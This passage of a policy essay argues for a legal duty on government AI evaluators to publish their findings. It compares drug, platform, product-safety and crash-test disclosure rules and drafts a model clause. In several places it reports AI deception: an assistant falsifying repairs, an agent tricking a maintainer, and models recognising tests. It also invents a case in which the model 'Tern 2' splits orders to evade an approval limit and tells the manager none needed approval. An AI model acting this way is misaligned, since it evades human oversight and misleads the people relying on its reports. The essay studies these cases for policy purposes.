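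2. It takes reasonable steps to ensure that the information is accurate, that publication is fair in the circumstances, and that publication serves the purposes of the act.
3. If the company claims that a document is inaccurate and the commission decides to release it anyway, it gives at least five days' notice.
4. The company may ask a federal court to block the release.

Congress set these periods in 2008 by halving the original 30 and 10 days. The commission can shorten the 15 days if it publishes a finding that public health and safety require it. Section 6(b)'s notice rules do not apply to products the commission has reasonable cause to believe violate a safety rule. If the commission publishes something inaccurate or misleading that reflects badly on a product's safety, it must publish a retraction with similar prominence.

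The section 6(b) procedure also covers freedom of information requests. In *Consumer Product Safety Commission v. GTE Sylvania* (1980), consumer groups had requested accident reports about televisions, and the manufacturers sued to stop their release. The Supreme Court held that the commission had to follow the procedure before releasing the reports.

There seems to be no regular public count of how much information the section delays or keeps secret. A mistake in 2019 showed the harm that withholding information can do, when the commission accidentally gave the magazine *Consumer Reports* data that still identified manufacturers. The magazine linked the Fisher-Price Rock 'n Play, an inclined sleeper for babies, to at least 32 deaths, and Fisher-Price recalled about 4.7 million of the sleepers within days. Shortly before, the commission and Fisher-Price had issued a warning that mentioned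 only ten deaths.

The emphasis on accuracy would suit reports of deceptive behaviour. A developer could point out that one of six "falsified" repairs had worked, without having to claim that the count was secret. But it could also use the comment period to argue that "deceptive" was unfair, and a cautious agency might choose vaguer wording to avoid a lawsuit.

### Published crash tests

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, has crash-tested new cars and published the results since the late 1970s. Federal law (49 U.S.C. 32302) requires it to provide safety information to the public in a simple form that lets buyers compare car models. It gets the cars from dealers and follows published test procedures.

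Nobody proposes redactions to the results, because the agency gets them by testing cars that anyone can buy. It publishes detailed test reports, instrument readings and film online, along with the star ratings. Since September 2007, new cars have had to display any available ratings on their window stickers. A manufacturer generally has to add a new rating to cars it builds 30 or more days after the agency notifies it. The agency has a separate procedure for secrets that companies submit, which requires them to mark what they want kept confidential and justify it.

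The statute sets no deadline for publishing an individual test and gives the manufacturer no special appeal. An ordinary lawsuit might fail. In *Industrial Safety Equipment Association v. EPA* (1988), manufacturers challenged a government guide that discouraged the use of some of their respirators around asbestos. An appeals court held that publishing the guide was not reviewable agency action under the Administrative Procedure Act. A carmaker challenging a poor star rating would probably face the same objection.

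Publication seems to have influenced car design. By the mid-2000s most cars the agency tested earned four or five stars for frontal crashes, so the ratings no longer separated good cars from average ones. The agency introduced harder tests for the 2011 model year.

### The four regimes compared

The four regimes give companies very different amounts of control over what the public sees.

| | EMA Policy 0070 | Digital Services Act, Article 42 | US section 6(b) | US crash tests |
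|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes removals | Company | Company | Company comments on the agency's draft or summary | Nobody |
| Who decides | Agency | Company, with the full text going to regulators | Agency | Agency |
| Test | Not public, and disclosure may harm a legitimate economic interest | Confidentiality, service security, public security or harm to users | Accuracy, fairness and relevance to the act's purposes | None for the results |
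| Deadline | 120 days after the committee's opinion | Three months after the audit report | At least 15 days' notice, with exceptions | None for publishing a test |
| Appeal | Court | No special route for readers | Company can ask a court to block release | No special route |
| Measured results | 76% of claims rejected in the first year; 0.01% of pages redacted | No official count found | No official count found | Test results public; no redactions to count |

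Article 9 of the EU's 2026 implementing regulation on AI models is closest to Policy 0070, because the company must justify its claims and the Commission can reject them. METR's reviews add a published opinion on the redactions from someone outside both the company and the government, which none of the four requires.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Crash tests are a good precedent for testing a model already on public sale, because the evaluator can buy it as a crash tester buys a car. For an unreleased model, the evaluator depends on the developer, which can respond to an unwelcome report by withholding its next model. A drug company cannot respond to the European Medicines Agency in the same way without giving up its European application.

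Policy 0070 covers some products that never go on sale, because the agency aims to publish the clinical reports within 150 days even if a company withdraws its application. But patents often protect a drug after its trial results become public, whereas an AI developer may have only secrecy to protect how it trained a model. Developers would therefore probably have valid grounds to redact more than one page in 10,000. METR broadly accepted all five of Anthropic's redactions, which is consistent with this, but the sample is tiny and Anthropic could have vetoed the review.

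Publishing test procedures also affects cars and models differently. A manufacturer that designs a car to pass a known frontal crash test usually makes it safer in similar crashes. Because of evaluation awareness, a model might pass a known honesty test without becoming more honest in use. Volkswagen created a similar problem in cars when it programmed diesels to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. Regulators could catch this by measuring exhaust on the road, but evaluators have no equally simple way to observe a model in all its ordinary uses.

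The EMA's updated guidance allows temporary redaction of interim results from trials that are still "blinded", meaning that participants or researchers do not know who is receiving which treatment (EMA's *Summary of changes to the ‘External guidance’*). Publishing these results would spoil the research, but that reason for secrecy ends when the trial is unblinded. A similar exception for AI evaluations could last much longer, because an evaluator may want to reuse the same tasks on every new model for years.

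Reviewing every line would also be difficult. In the Hugging Face case, many transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even at one million tokens each, or roughly 1,500 pages, 1,300 transcripts would fill almost two million pages. A single incident would then produce more pages than the EMA published in its first year. Officials could apply Policy 0070's procedure to a written report and a few dozen extracts, but could not realistically ask a developer to justify redactions across the whole record.

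The timetable would also need to change. AISI reported on GPT-6 Astra on 28 September 2026 and on its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 1 December. A 120-day redaction process starting on 28 September would have delayed the first report until late January, eight weeks after the report on the newer model. With the 15 days in section 6(b), customers could have learned about GPT-6 Astra while it was still the latest model.

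## What a duty to publish would have to say

AISI, CAISI and the Commission may all keep their evaluations of models private. If a law only ordered evaluators to publish their findings, officials could avoid publishing by leaving a report in draft, giving the tests to another agency or promising a developer secrecy. A workable duty to publish needs clauses that prevent this and still protect what should stay secret.

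### Which tests the duty covers

The duty should cover any public authority that evaluates a model, and any contractor that does so on its behalf. This would be safer than naming specific bodies, since CAISI has no statute of its own and AISI is changing departments. If a law named only CAISI, an administration could move the tests to the NSA and not have to publish the results.

American bills usually define the models they cover by computing power. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) both set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The FRONTIER Act also limits its outside risk assessments to developers that, over three years, took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Such thresholds spare small companies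 the cost of compliance. A duty on the government to publish would cost developers little, so it could cover every model the authority tests.

The duty to publish should begin when testing ends. If it began only when officials concluded that a model was deceptive, they could avoid it by never reaching a conclusion. The duty should also cover clean results, because otherwise readers could not tell a model that passed from an untested one.

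American law already imposes a duty to publish on many trials of drugs and medical devices. Under 42 U.S.C. 282(j), the organisation responsible must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and generally report the results within a year of completion, whatever they show. It can delay reporting on a new drug until 30 days after approval. An AI evaluator could similarly register each test when it starts, so that there is a public record even if the test is abandoned, and keep the model's name private until launch.

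### What the report must contain

A publication law needs its own definition of deceptive behaviour, because the definitions in current bills serve other purposes. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill defines "scheming behavior" as attempts "to deceive human designers or operators". The Mythos 5 agent that tried to trick a software maintainer might not meet this definition, since the maintainer neither designed nor operated the agent. The FRONTIER Act, like California's law, counts deception as an incident only when it occurs outside tests designed to elicit it. The AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down dangerous systems, excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). These exclusions make sense for incident reports, but in a publication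 law they would exempt most of what government evaluators find.

A better definition would cover any run in which the model misled a person or hid what it did. For each such finding, the law should require at least:

- the model's name and version
- the test conditions, including which safeguards were off and what the instructions allowed
- the number of runs, and the number in which the behaviour occurred
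- what the model did, whom it misled and what harm followed
- the evidence of concealment, and any sign that the model recognised the test
- the known limits of the method
- the developer's response, and the result of any retest

GAO, Congress's audit office, tested four chatbots, and its tests show why the number of runs and the limits matter. GAO ran one test on each model, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*. MeriTalk reported that GAO agreed with Anthropic that one test per model was too few for statistical significance and did not support comparisons between platforms. Without those details, a reader might have concluded that the four chatbots were equally unsafe.

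### Deadlines, redactions and disputes

For a model already on sale, a deadline of 45 days after the last test would give evaluators time to check transcripts and hear from the developer. For an unreleased model, the report could wait until launch, when customers first need it. The law should count supply to selected partners as a launch, or it would miss models like Mythos 5.1. The FRONTIER Act's definition of "deploy" would work here because it covers making a model available to a third party for use, but excludes access given mainly for evaluation.

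Some models, like the main one in the Hugging Face attack, are not meant for release, though their developers may use them internally. A law could require the government to publish an anonymized report on such a model after a year.

The statute should list the permitted grounds for redaction: trade secrets, classified information, personal data, details that would help someone cause serious harm, and test material still in use. Embarrassment and lost sales should not be on the list. After a model launches, none of these grounds should allow redaction of its name, the test conditions or the counts. The only exception should be a count whose publication, a reviewer agrees, would itself damage national security.

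Developers should get a draft and a short period to comment, such as the 15 days in American product safety law. GAO's report shows that a company can comment on findings without being able to veto them. MeriTalk reports that OpenAI asked GAO to clarify where details in the attack plans had come from. GAO pointed to its methodology and kept its finding that ChatGPT had supplied usable information.

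An evaluator that needs access to a developer's next model is badly placed to reject that developer's objections, and a minister may have political reasons to accept them, so someone else should settle disputes. In Britain, a judge of the First-tier Tribunal could do it, since the tribunal already hears freedom of information appeals and can examine secret material in closed session. Congress could not simply give the decision to GAO, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that Congress could not give executive powers to GAO's head, whom Congress can remove. GAO could check redactions and report on them, but a federal judge would be a safer choice to order publication.

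### The full report and legal protection

Legislators should receive the unredacted report in confidence, so that someone outside the executive can see what officials removed. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would give Congress an analysis of test outcomes within 360 days, with yearly updates, but not the underlying reports. Developers will worry that legislators might release the unredacted report, as a House committee did with the Commission's decision against X. Showing the most sensitive pages only in a secure reading room would reduce that risk.

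A statute can also remove most of the legal risk for the evaluator. In the United States, a clear duty to publish would make the disclosure "authorized by law" under the Trade Secrets Act. In Britain, Parliament could protect AISI from claims for breach of confidence, and from libel claims over reports made in good faith. Developers should still be able to ask a court whether officials followed the statute, and officials should have to correct mistakes as prominently as they published them.

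Old promises of secrecy are harder to undo. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker objected to the government disclosing safety data it had submitted. The Supreme Court held that revealing trade secrets submitted under a statutory guarantee of confidentiality could be a taking of property, for which the government must pay. The company had no such claim for data it submitted after the law changed to allow disclosure. An American duty to publish should therefore apply only to tests that start after it takes effect, and should override any later agreement that conflicts with it.

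Someone also has to be able to enforce the duty. A defined report with a set deadline is specific enough for an American court to order. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court allowed voters to sue over information that they said a statute required to be public. Congress could remove most of the doubt about who can sue by giving any person that right, as it does under the Freedom of Information Act.

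### A draft clause and an invented finding

A short version might read:

> (1) A public authority that tests an AI model must publish a report within 45 days of the last test, or on the day the developer first supplies the model to customers, whichever is later. If a year passes and the developer has not supplied the model to customers, the authority must publish the report without naming either. (2) The report must give the model's name and version, the test conditions, the number of runs, the number in which the model misled a person or hid what it did, and a summary of the evidence. (3) The authority may remove other information only if publishing it would reveal a trade secret, classified information or a private person's identity, materially help someone cause serious harm, or spoil a test still in use. It must mark each removal and state the ground. (4) The developer has 15 days to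 comment on a draft. An independent reviewer must decide any dispute within a further 10 days. (5) An agreement that conflicts with this section has no effect.

Suppose an evaluator tests an unreleased model, Tern 2, which does the purchasing for a simulated warehouse. It must ask a manager to approve any order above £1,000. In 12 of 80 runs, it splits a large order into smaller ones to stay below the limit. In nine of those runs, it then tells the manager that no order needed approval. In the other three, it tells the manager that it split the order, so it has cheated but not deceived anyone. Testing ends on 20 March, and the developer plans to launch on 1 June.

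The evaluator sends a draft on 1 May. The developer points out that the model disclosed the split in one of the nine runs, in an attachment the evaluator overlooked. The evaluator checks and changes the count to eight. The developer also wants the count removed because rivals will advertise it, but that is not a permitted ground. It objects to quotations from the model's hidden reasoning and to a description of the tool that detects split orders. By 26 May, the reviewer decides that the evaluator should paraphrase the reasoning and replace the description with a label identifying what it covered.

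On 1 June customers can read that Tern 2 split an order and misled the manager in 8 of 80 runs, and that it split an order but said so in 4 others. They can also read whether its reasoning suggested it knew the manager was simulated.

The clause works less well if the developer brings the launch forward to 5 May, because the report would then be due before the comment period ended. The law could let the evaluator publish up to 25 days late, or require it to publish the required facts at launch and add the rest later. Publishing at launch would serve customers better, but here it would have given them the wrong count.

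### What current proposals would require

No pending American bill appears to require government evaluators to publish their own results. Several bills would require testing, and some would make developers publish more.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would make testing compulsory. Developers would have to join an Energy Department programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. They could not release a covered model without taking part, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day. But the bill provides for "classified" testing, and the developer would receive the formal report. It also calls for classified outside assessments "to maintain transparency", presumably to officials.

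The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in the House on 10 November 2026, would give the NSA 30 days to review a model before release, with a possible 30-day extension. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the NSA would look for capabilities that could assist cyberattacks or chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The agency might therefore pass a coding assistant that lied about its repairs without mentioning the lies.

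Three broader bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external use. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), promises more transparency "from frontier labs" but does not mention publishing the evaluators' findings. The MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act rely on independent organisations for assessments, so a publication clause in either would also have to cover those organisations.

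| Proposal | Who tests or assesses | Power to block a release | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Energy Department | If the developer does not take part | Reports to developers and Congress only |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | Generally, until the developer follows its recommendations | No duty reported |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Yes | Transparency duties on developers |
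| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Yes, through licensing | No duty on government reported |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Yes | Developers publish safety frameworks |

Other proposals would establish CAISI by statute. The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft from June, would authorise $100 million a year for it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The narrower AI Security and Innovation Act would provide $20 million and in effect let CAISI continue its present work with more stability, Transformer reported. A statute would make CAISI harder to abolish, but officials could still tell it not to publish unless the statute prohibited that. Funding also matters, because a small team that has to redact every report will run fewer tests.

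Congress is unlikely to settle any of this before January, when Democrats take control of both houses (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Bills that have not passed by then will lapse, so sponsors could add a publication clause when they reintroduce them. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. That delay is too long for a publication clause, since evaluators already write reports and could start publishing much sooner.

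In Britain, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill in September 2026, and a Commons committee did the same in November. A new regulator with power to demand access would still need a separate instruction to publish. The government has not even accepted the case for compulsory testing. When an MP asked about it in October 2025, Narayan replied that AISI tested models "in voluntary collaboration" with developers. The following April, Narayan said that the vast majority of AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use", such as in a hospital or a bank.

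Parliament could require AISI to publish without regulating developers. That would be the simplest reform, but also the most open to the objection that developers would stop cooperating.

### Whether publication would cost access

A developer that dislikes a duty to publish could weaken the testing without refusing it. It could supply the model a week before launch instead of a month, hide the model's reasoning, keep the safeguards on, or have lawyers answer the evaluators' questions. The evaluator would find less, and outsiders might not notice. The duty could also penalize cooperation, because the company that gave the deepest access would have the longest list of published faults.

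The harm from reduced access could outweigh the benefit of publication. Suppose that, with deep private access, an evaluator finds ten faults in a year and developers fix eight before launch. Under a duty to publish, developers grant less access, so the evaluator finds only four of those ten and developers fix three. The public would read about four faults instead of none, but would be using models with seven unfixed faults instead of two. Narayan, speaking for the British government, made a related point when he said that AISI's findings lead to "tangible changes" in models before release.

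No country has imposed a duty to publish on a government evaluator of frontier models, so it is unknown how far access would fall under one. The indirect evidence is mildly reassuring, since AISI kept its access to OpenAI's models after publishing unwelcome findings about them. But AISI chose what to publish and when, and may have kept developers' goodwill by leaving things out.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both said they would accept compulsory testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a mandatory CAISI evaluation before release as the centrepiece of OpenAI's proposed federal framework. Under that framework, CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed the deadline. According to a spokesperson in CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, Anthropic's draft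 bill would require developers to test their models, get them independently evaluated and be transparent about the findings. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that in November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed independent evaluators with "employee-like access".

This support weakens the claim that developers would withdraw from government testing, but it is less relevant to whether they would accept publication of the results. OpenAI can welcome a CAISI test and still object to CAISI publishing how often its model lied. Companies also propose rules partly to prevent stricter ones, and Anthropic's draft would override some state laws.

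If testing were compulsory, developers could no longer bargain over whether to supply a model, but they could still be unhelpful. A government can order a developer to hand over weights and logs, but it is much harder to compel an engineer to mention that a test was faulty, as Anthropic's staff did when they spoke to METR. American law also limits compelled access. According to thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the draft's auditor-access provision had "Fourth Amendment problems". The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches, and in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the Supreme Court held that hotels must have a chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review a demand for their guest records before being punished for refusing. An access law could avoid this problem by letting a developer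 challenge an order quickly, before any fine began.

Delaying publication until launch answers a different part of the objection, because competitors learn nothing early and the developer has time to fix the fault. The report can then give the rates before and after the fix, so a company that cooperated gets credit for the improvement. This removes much, but not all, of the penalty for granting deep access.

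A government could also buy AI services only from developers that accept publication of their evaluation results. This requires no general power over the industry and would work for companies that want public contracts, but it would not reach developers that can do without them. Anthropic, for example, continued to release frontier models after the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February 2026.

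Evaluators can also test released models without any cooperation, as GAO did, so a developer cannot keep its model's ordinary behaviour out of a public report by withdrawing from a voluntary agreement. However, all four platforms at some point refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, and GAO could not see hidden reasoning.

The objection is therefore strong against immediately publishing everything an evaluator learns before launch, but much weaker against a duty to publish the name, conditions and counts once customers have the model. A cautious legislature could start with tests of models already on sale, compare how much access developers gave before and after the duty took effect, and then extend it to tests done before launch.

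### Countries without a major developer

A country that hosts no major developer can still order its own evaluators to publish their results. It can also require companies that sell there to meet certain conditions, including giving access for testing after launch. If a company's local subsidiary refuses, the country can fine it. Its evaluators can test open-weight models without the developer's permission.

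A government cannot easily compel access to a model that the developer keeps abroad and has not offered for sale. British inspectors, for example, have no right to enter a laboratory in California, and a court order may have little effect on a company with no staff or assets in the country. A government also cannot override another government's decisions. A British statute could not have undone the American order of June 2026 that cut off foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models.

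American developers may be less free to refuse their own government than a foreign one. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the American testing framework is "voluntary" in name only. Other governments have to rely mainly on the value of their markets. The European Union can threaten a large developer with the loss of hundreds of millions of customers, but a small country that demanded too much might get the product late or not at all. Several small countries could improve their position by adopting the same access and publication rules.

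Britain could enforce a duty to publish more easily against some AI developers than others. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so British courts could reach its staff and offices, although its parent company is American. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their main operations in the United States.

A country in this position could also require developers to hand over any evaluation they have received from another government before they can sell a model there. If CAISI had privately told a developer that its model falsified repairs, the country would then find out. American classification or a nondisclosure agreement could block the transfer, but the country could still require the developer to declare that a report existed. Its own evaluators would then know which model to buy and test.
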